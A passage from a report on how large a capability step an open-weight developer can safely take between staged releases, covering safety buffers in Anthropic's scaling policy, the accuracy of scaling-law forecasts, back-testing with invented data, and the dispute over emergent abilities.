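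Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that even stating an interval was unusual. Of the 12 companies whose safety policies they scored, 7 received 10% or less for specifying how often they would test, while Anthropic received 100% and NAVER 90%. Companies earned these scores for making a commitment, so NAVER's 90% is no evidence that six is a good number.

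Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an example in which compute triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute rises ninefold. At that pace, a twofold step takes about 4 months, a fourfold step 8 and a sixfold step 10, while three months brings a factor of only 1.7 (own calculations). With smooth progress, the three-monthly tests that Anthropic, Google and NAVER also planned would therefore usually have come well before the compute trigger. A publisher doesn't get this extra protection, because the public receives the whole step on the day of the release, however gradually the developer built up to it.

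### Why Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer

Anthropic withdrew the buffer in October 2024 but kept the factor of four. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed that way. A model met this threshold if its gain on automated tests in risky domains was equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated (up from three months in the 2023 policy).

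In the assessment, the company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level unless widely available techniques for improving it advanced surprisingly fast. The company left some safety margin in case someone modified or stole the model in the following months, but it did not quantify the margin and said such effects were very difficult to estimate.

In its policy's change log, Anthropic says it made the change because specific testing methods can go out of date as research advances, and because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer a company should require. It called such a buffer an aspirational goal. Instead of setting a number, it required its testers to match the effort they expected from real adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results. By 2026 the policy contained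 no fixed multiple, and the company relied on judgement to decide which models were significantly more capable.

Anthropic was right about the state of the science. It had never tested a model at the threshold of concern, so it couldn't check where that threshold lay. Its first year also showed that E was a practical problem. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's announcement of the change as posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a review in which the company found some tests where standard techniques might have got slightly better results. These techniques included letting the model reason step by step and taking the best of several answers. Anthropic concluded that its models were still far enough from the thresholds. But if careful testers can overlook well-known techniques, a buffer of exactly six suggests more precision than the tests can deliver.

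A company that drops the number still needs the buffer. If it waits for a fourfold increase before its next full assessment, it is relying on the last assessed model being at least 4 × E × G below the threshold of concern. A company that believes this has a rough lower limit for B, even if it hasn't written that limit down. Otherwise, it should do that assessment sooner.

A written number also lets outsiders see when a company changes its standard. Stelling and colleagues make this argument for explicit limits on acceptable risk, and separately call for safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. A cut in the buffer from six to three is much easier to notice than a company starting to accept a smaller distance as "sufficiently far".

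A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly complained that the company's own judgement had replaced objective triggers. Another replied that the 2023 policy hadn't fully specified its tests either. The first commenter accepted this, but still thought the conditions had become weaker. Both points seem fair. The old policy let Anthropic respond to an alert by deciding that the test had been too cautious, so the sixfold buffer never bound the company as tightly as it appears to.

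A developer that publishes weights has more reason to keep a rough number than Anthropic had, because a publisher can't correct a bad judgement later. Uncertainty about the buffer is a reason to plan with a low estimate of it. Suppose a developer's experts put B between 3 and 12, and E × G is at most 1.5. The largest step is then between 2 and 8, and the developer should plan on 2 (own illustration). If the low end of B falls below E × G, the developer's evidence doesn't support any step.

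### The growth rule

The buffer rule needs a threshold of concern, but some harms have no obvious one. Fraud and harassment, for example, may just gradually become more common as models improve. For these harms, the developer can instead limit how much the risk increases from one stage to the next. Like the first form of the rule, this one is the report's own derivation.

Let R be an upper limit on the risk from the earlier model, such as the number of serious incidents it could cause in a year. Suppose that risk grows no faster than effective compute raised to some power L (which has nothing to do with the loss in the earlier formulas). A step of S then multiplies the risk by at most S^L, so the risk from the next model is at most

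R × S^L

If the developer can tolerate a risk K times as large as the earlier limit, the step S has to satisfy S^L ≤ K, or S ≤ K^(1/L). With K = 10 and L = 2, the largest step is the square root of 10, or about 3.2.

The results in the table depend heavily on L. The last three columns show how much the limit on risk would rise if a publisher used companies' testing intervals as steps (own calculations).

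| L | Largest step with a tenfold tolerance | Increase at S = 2 | Increase at S = 4 | Increase at S = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4 times | 16 times | 36 times |
| 3 | 2.2 | 8 times | 64 times | 216 times |
| 5 | 1.6 | 32 times | 1,024 times | 7,776 times |

L could plausibly be 2 or more. If an attack has four stages whose chances of success multiply, as in the model by Anterola and colleagues, and an AI model's help raises each chance in proportion to the square root of effective compute, the overall chance rises with the square of effective compute. Doubling the compute would then raise each chance by only 41% but make the whole attack four times as likely to succeed (own calculation). No chance can exceed 100%, so this growth must eventually stop, but attacks that are very unlikely to succeed today could become much more likely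 to succeed before it does.

The developer also needs a believable value for R, and a period without serious incidents after the earlier release is weaker evidence for one than it may seem. If such incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, a year without any is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to three a year (own calculation). That may be good enough for common, minor harms, but it is almost no evidence that a catastrophe would happen less than once in a thousand years. For catastrophes, the limit has to come from tests and from analysis of what an attacker would need.

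Smaller steps don't help unless each release produces new evidence. With L = 2, two 3.2-fold steps multiply the original limit by about 100, as a single tenfold step would. To benefit from the smaller steps, the developer has to use what it learns from the first release to establish a new, lower limit before the second.

### What happens without a limit on growth

Suppose the developer refuses to assume any value for L because nobody knows how fast risk grows. With a tenfold tolerance, the largest step is 1.26 if L is 10 and 1.02 if L is 100. As L rises without limit, the largest step shrinks towards 1, which is no step.

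The same result follows without the formula. Risk could stay acceptable for every model up to the strongest one published so far, then become catastrophic for any model even slightly stronger. All observations of the published models fit this possibility as well as they fit a gentle rise. The record of earlier releases therefore can't rule out a catastrophe for any step above 1, however small, unless the developer makes an assumption about how fast risk can grow.

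The buffer rule also relies on such an assumption, though it is easier to overlook. A developer that has never tested a model at the threshold of concern has to infer where the threshold lies, usually by assuming that dangerous abilities will keep rising with effective compute at about the rate seen so far. If an ability appears suddenly, the real threshold could be just above the latest model, whatever value the developer has chosen for B. Watching a single published model for longer can't show whether this is the case. The developer needs measurements from several models of different strengths, and some evidence that the trend among the weaker ones predicts the abilities of the stronger ones.

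## Testing how far results from earlier stages extrapolate

Researchers routinely use small models to predict how well a much larger one will do, mostly to avoid wasting an expensive training run on a bad design. A developer that publishes weights in stages can use the same methods, and the errors researchers report give some idea of how large a step such a prediction can cover. Below, "the gap" means the predicted model's compute divided by that of the largest model used to make the prediction. When a developer predicts the next stage from the stages so far, the gap is the step, S.

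None of this research was about weight releases, and nearly all of it tested harmless skills such as answering science questions.

### From compute to loss, and from loss to a score

The usual prediction has two parts. The first is the scaling law for loss, L = L₀ + a / C^b. The developer fits it to the losses of several smaller models and extends it to the compute of the larger one. A second curve then turns the predicted loss into a test score. It is often S-shaped:

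score = s₀ + (s₁ − s₀) / (1 + e^(k(L − Lₘ)))

Here s₀ is the score a model would get by guessing, s₁ is the highest score it could reach, Lₘ is the loss at which the score is halfway between s₀ and s₁, and k sets how steeply the score rises as the loss falls.

Each part adds error, and the second can magnify an error from the first. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100% and k is 10. If the true loss is 0.03 lower than predicted, a model forecast to score 50% will score about 57%, but one forecast to score 2% will score only 2.7% (own illustration). Small models are often on the flat lower part of the curve, so it is hard to tell from their scores where the steep part begins. Two models with the same average loss can also get quite different scores on a particular task.

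Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, measured the second part alone. They used each model's true loss as the input to S-shaped curves, which removed any error from predicting the loss. The curves' predictions were still off by an average of 3.6 percentage points across 66 tasks. The team's own predictor, a small neural network, was off by 2.0 points. It uses the model's probabilities for individual tokens and its task scores from earlier in training.

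A developer can also leave the loss out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted the score directly from compute with

−log(score) = A / C^α

where A and α are constants fitted separately for each task, and the score is rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. In their comparison the direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-part method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, one of the two-part curves matched the smaller models better than a direct formula did and then predicted the larger models worse. A close fit to the existing stages is therefore weak evidence that a forecast for the next one will be good.

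### How far the loss curve holds

Loss is the easier half to predict, and a fitted curve can sometimes predict it across a very large gap in compute. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) fitted a loss curve to five models with at most 411 million parameters. The curve predicted the loss of a model with 6.9 billion parameters to within 0.7%. That model used about 280 times the compute of the largest one in the fit (own calculation).

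But in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, Xiao (2024) found that the same kind of curve extrapolated much less well. Xiao fitted a curve to five models from each of two training recipes. Actual losses departed from the curve at about 7.5 times the largest fitted compute under one recipe and about 25 times under the other (own calculations). The curves also predicted that one recipe would overtake the other at more than ten times the compute at which it actually did. Xiao notes that OpenAI reported accurate predictions for GPT-4 over compute gaps of 1,000 and even 10,000 times, though it is unclear what made them possible.

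How far results extrapolate depends on how well researchers tune the small models, as well as on the size of the gap. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, varied the number of training settings they tried at each model size. They found no visible scaling law with 4 or 16 settings, one that predicted poorly with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. That last curve, fitted to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, held for a model with 268 million. This model was about 8 times the size of the largest one used in the fit, and took about 62 times the compute if the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size (own calculations).

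Their predictions became unreliable further from the data. They fitted the same law to several independent samples of 128 runs each, and the curves agreed near the data but gave very different values for L₀, the loss that no amount of compute removes. L₀ has little effect on predictions close to the data but comes to dominate them as the gap grows. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same pattern in general terms: uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast range in proportion to the logarithm of the gap, and having to estimate L₀ widens it more.

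The accuracy of an extrapolation also depends on the formula used. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) compared two formulas for predicting loss. The usual one adds a term for model size to a term for the amount of text, and the new one raises that sum to a fitted power. On the team's own training runs, for models about ten times beyond the range of the fit, the usual formula had an error of 5.2% and the new one 0.7%. On a second set of runs, their errors on the most distant models were similar, at 2.5% and 2.3%. A developer with results from only a few stages would find it hard to tell in advance how much the choice of formula would matter.

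Because the exponent b is small, these errors grow when the developer converts them to effective compute. If L₀ makes up two-thirds of the loss, a 0.7% error in the total loss becomes a factor of about 1.15 in effective compute if b is 0.15, and about 1.5 if b is 0.05. A 5.2% error becomes a factor of nearly 3 even if b is 0.15 (own illustration). After allowing for E and G, an error that size could use up most of a sixfold buffer.

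In a more recent test, described in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) trained one model with 8 times the largest compute in their fit. Its loss was only 0.03 below the forecast, so the model was slightly better than they expected. Underestimating a model is the dangerous error for a publisher, but this error was small, and a single run can't show how often larger ones occur.

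They trained models that gain layers partway through training, and their main result is that the advantage over a standard design grows with scale. A standard model would have needed about 1.6 times as much compute to match theirs at the top of the fitted range, and 1.8 times as much at the size of the final run. They project 2.7 times as much at the scale of a modern commercial model. If a developer adopts a method like this for its next stage, a curve fitted to the old stages will underestimate the new model, and a correction measured on small models will be too small.

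### Averages are easier to predict than single tasks

Gadre and colleagues then predicted task scores, adding a 1.4-billion-parameter model to the fit. This narrowed the compute gap, with the 6.9-billion-parameter model using about 24 times as much compute as the added model (own calculation). Their abstract gives 20 times because it compares the 6.9-billion-parameter model with all the models in the fit combined.

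For the average error rate over 17 tasks, their forecasts were off by 0.05% to 2.9% of the true value, depending on the training data. For four single tasks, they were off by 2% to 82%. On HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage, the error was about 80% for two of the three sets of training data. Some single-task forecasts were too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel in the average.

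Even the good average depended on the extra model. When Gadre and colleagues left it out of the second curve, the error for one set of training data rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. The most informative model is probably the one closest to the target, which for a developer will usually be the one from the latest stage.

The 17 tasks were also the easier part of a set of 46. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to use. Small changes in the set-up could change the pattern. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell with scale in one research group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's. The two groups had trained on some of the same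 data, but one offered fewer answer choices.

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple got better results by training a large set of models in a consistent way. They fitted their direct formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, then used it to predict the results of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 tasks, the predictions were off by 2.0 points on average and by 5.6 points at worst, on a set of school mathematics problems.

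I don't think this refutes the 39% figure. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training data and the ratio of text to parameters fixed, and they excluded from the fit any model that scored less than 5 points above guessing. They also found that forecasts are reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. Under those conditions, performance on single tasks is fairly predictable over a modest gap. A developer can meet the first condition if it doesn't change its methods between stages, but if its early models all fail a test, it may not be able to meet the other two for that test.

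Chen and colleagues forecast very accurately across their gap of 8. They predicted that their model would score 0.384 on a standard average of many tasks, and it scored 0.387. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), which covers tests where the model has to write out an answer, gives more reason for optimism about large gaps. It reports useful forecasts on one benchmark from models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, and unreliable forecasts from smaller models.

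### Forecasts of agent, cyber and biology abilities

Forecasts of the abilities that worry publishers are much rarer. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues made some in February 2025, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and then used that rating to predict its test scores. They forecast that in January 2026 the best agents would solve 55% of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, with a simple set-up and 66% with a better one. For SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the forecasts were 54% and 87%.

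They checked six methods by hiding later models' scores and predicting them from earlier models' scores. Predictions for leading models were typically off by 8 to 20 points. The method they used for the cyber forecast was off by about 10, but they ran this check on six general tests of knowledge and reasoning, not on Cybench, so the error for cyber abilities could be larger.

In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the SWE-Bench tasks with the researchers' simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. That difference is larger than any of the study's average forecasting errors, so a forecast is of little use unless the developer tests every stage equally thoroughly.

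Nobody seems to have published a forecast of biology abilities along with its measured error. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes separate predictors for each danger, such as biology exams and skill at following instructions for biological risk, and coding and exploit-writing tests for cyber risk. This seems sensible, but the paper doesn't test how well these predictors work.

The table puts the results side by side. Errors in percent are relative to the true value, and errors in points are percentage points.

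| Prediction | Gap | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gadre and colleagues, loss | about 280 times | 0.7% |
| Xiao, loss under two recipes | 10 and 30 times | failed at about 7.5 and 25 times |
| Lourie and colleagues (2026), loss | 8 times the model size | accurate; wide disagreement further out |
| Videau and colleagues, loss | about 10 times | 0.7% or 5.2%, depending on the formula |
| Chen and colleagues, loss | 8 times | 0.03 too high |
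| Chen and colleagues, average score | 8 times | 0.3 points |
| Gadre and colleagues, average of 17 tasks | about 24 times | 0.05% to 2.9% |
| Gadre and colleagues, single tasks | about 24 times | 2% to 82% |
| Krajewski and colleagues, 12 single tasks | up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average, 5.6 at worst |
| Hu and colleagues, 66 single tasks | up to 5 times (rest of a training run) | 2.0 points on average |
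| Pimpale and colleagues, six general tests | later release dates | 8 to 20 points |

The loss results help a developer predict the step on a general scale, but they don't carry over to dangerous abilities. The averages don't either, because the ability to attack a network or grow a virus is more like a single task than an average of seventeen. The best guide is probably Krajewski and colleagues' work on single tasks, especially their two programming tests, since writing working code is part of attacking software. Their predictions were off by 1.7 points on the easier test and 1.5 points on the harder one. Models solved only about a ninth of the problems on the harder test, so the 1.5-point error was 13% of the score.

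Even this comparison is optimistic, for two reasons. The models in these experiments had no fine-tuning or tools, while a test of a dangerous ability should give a model both. Good tests of dangerous abilities are also hard, so a developer's first few stages may all score close to zero, leaving no trend to extrapolate. The developer can get more information from such a test by letting each model try every task many times and recording how often at least one attempt succeeds. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to repeated attempts on one of the programming tests, and its predictions were off by 2.8 points on runs that weren't used to fit it.

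On this evidence, I think a careful developer has some chance of predicting results across a gap of up to about 8. For dangerous abilities, I would want direct evidence from the developer's own models before trusting a forecast across a gap of any size.

### A back-test on the developer's own models

A developer can get that evidence by pretending not to know its latest results. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* does this with a series of compute caps, fitting only the models below each cap and predicting the most expensive one. The same idea works for a series of weight releases:

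1. Test every model on the same tasks, with the same tools, run-time budget and elicitation effort. Choose the formula before looking at the largest model's score.
2. Leave out the largest model, fit the formula to the rest and predict the score of the model left out. Compute an upper prediction limit as well, meaning a value that the real score should stay below 95% of the time.
3. Leave out the two largest models and predict the largest again, then the three largest, and so on. Each round tests a larger gap.
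4. Refit the formula to all the models and forecast the next one at several possible steps.
5. Drop any step larger than the gaps that passed the back-test. Of those that remain, choose the largest for which the upper limit is below the alert threshold.

In an invented example, a developer has published four models, with effective compute of 1, 4, 16 and 64 units. It has also trained three intermediate models that it never released. The alert threshold is a score of 55% on a test of cyberattack skills.

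| Effective compute | Status | Score (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | released | 8% |
| 2 | unreleased | 10% |
| 4 | released | 15% |
| 8 | unreleased | 18% |
| 16 | released | 19% |
| 32 | unreleased | 24% |
| 64 | released | 32% |

The developer converts the scores to log-odds and fits a straight line to them against the number of doublings of effective compute. It then predicts the 64-unit model's score from those of the smaller models (own calculations here and in the next table).

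| Largest model in the fit | Gap | Forecast | Upper limit | Real score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 2 times | 30% | 37% | 32% |
| 16 | 4 times | 31% | 42% | 32% |
| 8 | 8 times | 37% | 50% | 32% |

The real score is below the upper limit every time, so the line passes at all three gaps. This is only modest support, because all three rounds predict the same model's score, and any luck in that score affects them all. The developer could add rounds that predict the 32-unit model from smaller ones. If any real score had exceeded its limit, the developer should have widened the limits by at least the size of the miss or ruled out steps that large.

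Next, the developer forecasts the model it wants to release, first using only the four published models and then using all seven.

| Step | Forecast | Upper limit from four models | Upper limit from seven models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 37% | 51% | 43% |
| 4 times | 43% to 44% | 59% | 50% |
| 8 times | 50% | 66% | 58% |

With seven models, the largest of these steps that stays under the 55% threshold is a factor of 4, and with four models it is a factor of 2. The central forecasts are almost the same in both cases. A developer that looked only at the central forecasts would have approved a step of 8, because the forecast for that step, 50%, is also below the threshold.

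The developer should use the smaller of the steps allowed by this limit and the buffer rule. The back-test shows how large a step the developer can take before the next model's test result is likely to reach the alert threshold, but it makes no allowance for E or G. If the buffer rule allows a factor of 2, as in the earlier example, the developer should choose 2 even though the forecast would permit 4.

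### Why a few stages give wide limits

For a straight line, the upper limit is the forecast plus

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + d² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here n is the number of models, and s measures how far their results scatter around the line. Each xᵢ is one model's compute in doublings, x̄ is the average of these, and d is the distance from that average to the new model. The multiplier t accounts for the developer having to estimate the scatter from the same few models.

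When n is small, t is large. For a one-sided 95% limit, t is 6.3 with three models, 2.9 with four and 2.0 with seven. With two models the developer can't compute a limit, because a line always fits two points exactly. If the developer in the example had predicted its fourth stage from the first three, it would have forecast 29% with an upper limit of 75% (own calculation). The forecast was close to the actual 32%, but with such a high upper limit the developer would have had no good reason to rely on it.

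The limits widen with the step because of the last term under the root, since any error in the slope matters more as d grows. Extra models help when they are spread out, because that increases the sum in the term's denominator. Similarly, Lourie and colleagues say in *Small-Scale Experiments* that researchers can expect to learn far more from a few well-separated sizes than from many close together.

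In the example, including the three unreleased models halved the margin on a fourfold step, from 0.61 to 0.30 in log-odds. Most of the reduction came from the smaller t. The rest came from less scatter, which was an accident of the invented numbers. Training the three models would have taken 42 units of compute, about a sixth of what the next stage would need at a step of 4 (own calculation, assuming the same training method throughout). That is a fairly small amount of compute for doubling the step the forecast allows.

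Copies of one model saved partway through its training cost less than separate models, but they are less useful because they all share the peculiarities of a single run. They are also usually saved before developers lower the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights, towards the end of training. Lourie and colleagues found that lowering it reduced the squared error of their forecasts by 98%.

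More test tasks also help. On a test with 200 tasks, chance alone can move a score of 32% by about 6 points in either direction (own calculation). A longer test reduces this variation, but not the variation from real differences between training runs.

A common shortcut for setting the limits is to resample the existing results many times, refit the curve each time and report the spread of the forecasts. This makes the limits too narrow. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the spread measures only uncertainty about the curve, while a new model will also land some way off the curve. It recommends conformal prediction, which builds the interval from the errors of past forecasts, and says these must extrapolate in the same direction as the new one. But a one-sided 95% limit built this way needs at least 19 past errors (own calculation), far more than any likely series of releases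 can supply. With fewer, the developer has to assume something about the shape of the error distribution, as the formula above does.

Data from other developers' models could help a developer that has released only two or three stages. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates an underlying ability for each model family and uses it to build prediction intervals for untested models in that family. In one example, it predicts the results of larger Qwen 2 models from those with fewer than 8 billion parameters. However, Hu and colleagues found that ordinary fitted curves made errors about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones. Their neural network did better on unfamiliar families, and its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the real results across all their tests. Using other developers' data may therefore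 work if the developer first checks the intervals on its own models.

A change of training method causes the same problem within one developer's series, because it effectively puts the new model in a different family. The developer can address this by training a few small, unreleased models with the new method and running the back-test on them.

All of these limits assume that the trend continues, so they do not cover an ability that appears suddenly just beyond the fitted range. A developer can reduce that risk by training and testing an unreleased model between the latest stage and the next one. If that model uses twice the compute of the latest stage, a fourfold step in compute is only a twofold extrapolation from the strongest model tested. This makes the next model's score easier to predict, but public evidence about misuse, modification and defence still comes only from released models,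 so it has to be extrapolated across the full fourfold step.

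## Shortening the step where abilities may appear abruptly

Forecasts from earlier stages are least reliable for tasks that none of the earlier models could do. A model that goes from almost never completing an attack to completing one in five becomes useful to an attacker, and this can happen within one step even if its underlying skills improve smoothly.

Suppose a task has 50 parts and the model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each part with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰. Raising p from 90% to 97% raises the chance of completing the task from about 0.5% to about 22%, a factor of 42.

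The table extends this example by supposing that each doubling of effective compute removes a quarter of the failures on each part (own illustration).

| Effective compute | Reliability per part | Success at all 50 parts | Increase from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 82.2% | 0.006% | – |
| 2 | 86.7% | 0.08% | 14 times |
| 4 | 90.0% | 0.5% | 6.6 times |
| 8 | 92.5% | 2.0% | 3.9 times |
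| 16 | 94.4% | 5.5% | 2.7 times |
| 32 | 95.8% | 11.6% | 2.1 times |
| 64 | 96.8% | 20% | 1.7 times |

The success rate grows by the largest factor at the top of the table, where a test would be unlikely to detect the growth. At a true rate of 0.08%, a developer running 200 attempts would see no successes about 86% of the time. Under the growth rule, risk rises with effective compute to the power L. In the table, L is about 3.8 for the first doubling and 0.8 for the last (own calculations), so an L estimated from tasks that models can already do will be too low for tasks they still fail.

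In real tasks, however, a model that notices its mistakes can recover from some of them, and one very hard part can matter more than the other 49 combined.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The paper collects dozens of examples. GPT-3 models' scores on a set of arithmetic problems stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, but did not rise sharply until 68 billion parameters.

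People can easily misread a model's failure on a test. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing with a similar design and about eight times the compute.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. As in the 50-part example, if a model must get every digit of a sum right to score anything, steady improvement on each digit looks like a sudden gain. When they rescored GPT-3's answers by counting wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. They also tested the models on more problems and found that even the small ones did better than chance.

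"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. The paper also shows artificial jumps in image models, produced by choosing a suitable cut-off for success. But it says language models might still have some truly emergent abilities.

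Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, dispute parts of this analysis. They argue that counting wrong tokens can be a poor measure of arithmetic, since an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also object to the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, which counted a jump only above 100. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, though a publisher would want warning of the step from 20% to 90%.

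Wide gaps in size between the tested models can also exaggerate a jump. Berti and colleagues cite results for three-digit addition in which a 6-billion-parameter model scored 1%, a 13-billion one 8% and a 175-billion one 80%. The rise from 8% to 80% covers a 13-fold increase in size. Measured in log-odds per doubling of size, the rise from 1% to 8% was about twice as steep as the later one (own calculation). Someone extrapolating from the two smaller models would have expected a large gain.

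Later experiments found jumps that a smoother score doesn't remove. Berti and colleagues describe work by Du and colleagues on models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, where performance on two knowledge tests still jumped when the researchers measured the probability the models gave to the right answer. But Sun and Wang analysed thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and saw only gradual trends.

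Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that fits both findings. They trained hundreds of small models of different sizes on addition, changing only the random starting point among models of the same size. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, as some could add longer numbers than they had seen in training and others almost completely failed to. As size increased, the share of successful models rose fairly smoothly, but each model still either succeeded or failed. An average over many models can therefore rise smoothly even if a developer, who trains and releases one model at a time, sees a jump.

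The researchers found a similar split in real language models. They reset the last layers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and retrained 80 copies of each size on a mix of news text and practice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With 10% practice questions, the half-billion-parameter copies split into two groups, while the 1.5-billion-parameter copies all scored around or above the level of guessing. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of correct answers. However, it mostly separated models that had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format from models that hadn't, so it is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

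The point in training at which an ability appears can also vary between runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, while some smaller models never learned it. The models that learned the task did so abruptly and at different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average. The ability appeared when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied this attention pattern into a version saved just before the jump, that version could do most of the task.

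These models are tiny, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), published in October, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. A developer releasing weights doesn't need to settle the dispute. Some jumps are predictable with better measurement and others may not be, and a developer usually can't tell in advance which kind it faces.

### A smoother score leaves the real jump as large

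Suppose a developer scores the 50-part task by the share of parts completed. The rise from 90% to 97% looks modest, and the developer can extrapolate it from earlier models' scores much more easily than if those scores were all zero. But someone who needs all 50 parts to work still goes from succeeding about once in 200 attempts to once in five.

The developer should therefore use the smooth score for prediction, then convert the forecast back into the chance of completing the whole task before deciding on a step. Otherwise it may approve a seven-point gain without noticing that the real risk has risen 42-fold. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) similarly notes that the measure people care about is often discontinuous in practice.

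The conversion also magnifies forecast errors. If reliability is forecast at 97% but is actually 98%, the model completes the task 36% of the time instead of 22% (own calculation). The developer should therefore convert the upper prediction limit as well as the central forecast.

### Finding progress behind a zero score

The simplest method is to give partial credit. Wei and colleagues measured loss on six tasks from BIG-Bench and found that it improved as small models got larger, even while their scores stayed close to guessing. The loss showed progress that the scores had hidden, but it didn't show at what size the scores would rise.

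This works only if the test has the right difficulty. According to Stelling and colleagues, Microsoft uses a benchmark as a leading indicator of dangerous abilities only if the best models typically score below 70% and it has enough questions to average out randomness in the answers. A test meant to spot an ability before it appears should also include some parts that current models can already do.

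Separating easy questions from hard ones can help predict an abrupt jump in ability. Berti and colleagues describe work by Wu and Lo, who found that as models grew, results on hard questions first got worse and then improved, while results on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. The two patterns partly cancelled out, so the average score stayed flat until both turned upward. Fitting a separate curve to each group predicted the later jump better than fitting a single S-shaped curve. Wu and Lo mostly studied multiple-choice tests, so their findings may not carry over to agents.

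For longer tasks, the developer can test each milestone separately, starting the model from a point where a person has completed the earlier ones. In a hypothetical cyberattack test, a model has to find a weakness, write code that exploits it, reach a second machine and copy a file. If the success rates for these milestones are 60%, 5%, 20% and 50%, the estimated chance of completing the whole attack is 0.3%. Two hundred full attempts would produce no success about 55% of the time, but 100 attempts at each milestone would show clearly that writing the exploit is the main obstacle. If the next model raises that rate to 25%, the overall chance rises fivefold (own calculations). The estimate can be too high if the person hands over tidier work than the model would, or too low if the model finds a route that the milestones don't cover.

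Google DeepMind has studied how to estimate how close a model is to succeeding at a task it fails. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes this research as part of a possible early warning system that also included predictions from expert forecasters. It doesn't give an error rate for the estimates. The company had already made such judgements informally. *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, found that agents were not close to succeeding at most tasks that involved acquiring resources and improving themselves. The models could solve some entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with challenges that needed longer exploration and planning.

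A model's best attempts can also give warning of abilities that its average score hides. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on average than the human baseline on machine-learning research tasks, but that in two cases its best attempts beat the best solutions written by experts. Best attempts matter a great deal where an attacker can try many times and check the results easily, as with much software, and less where each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory.

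Prompting and training methods that fail on smaller models may still work on larger ones. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters, and that one kind of training on instructions hurt models of 8 billion parameters or fewer but helped much larger ones. These sizes are out of date, but developers should still retry methods that failed on the previous model when they test the next one.

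### Fine-tuning small models to predict an ability

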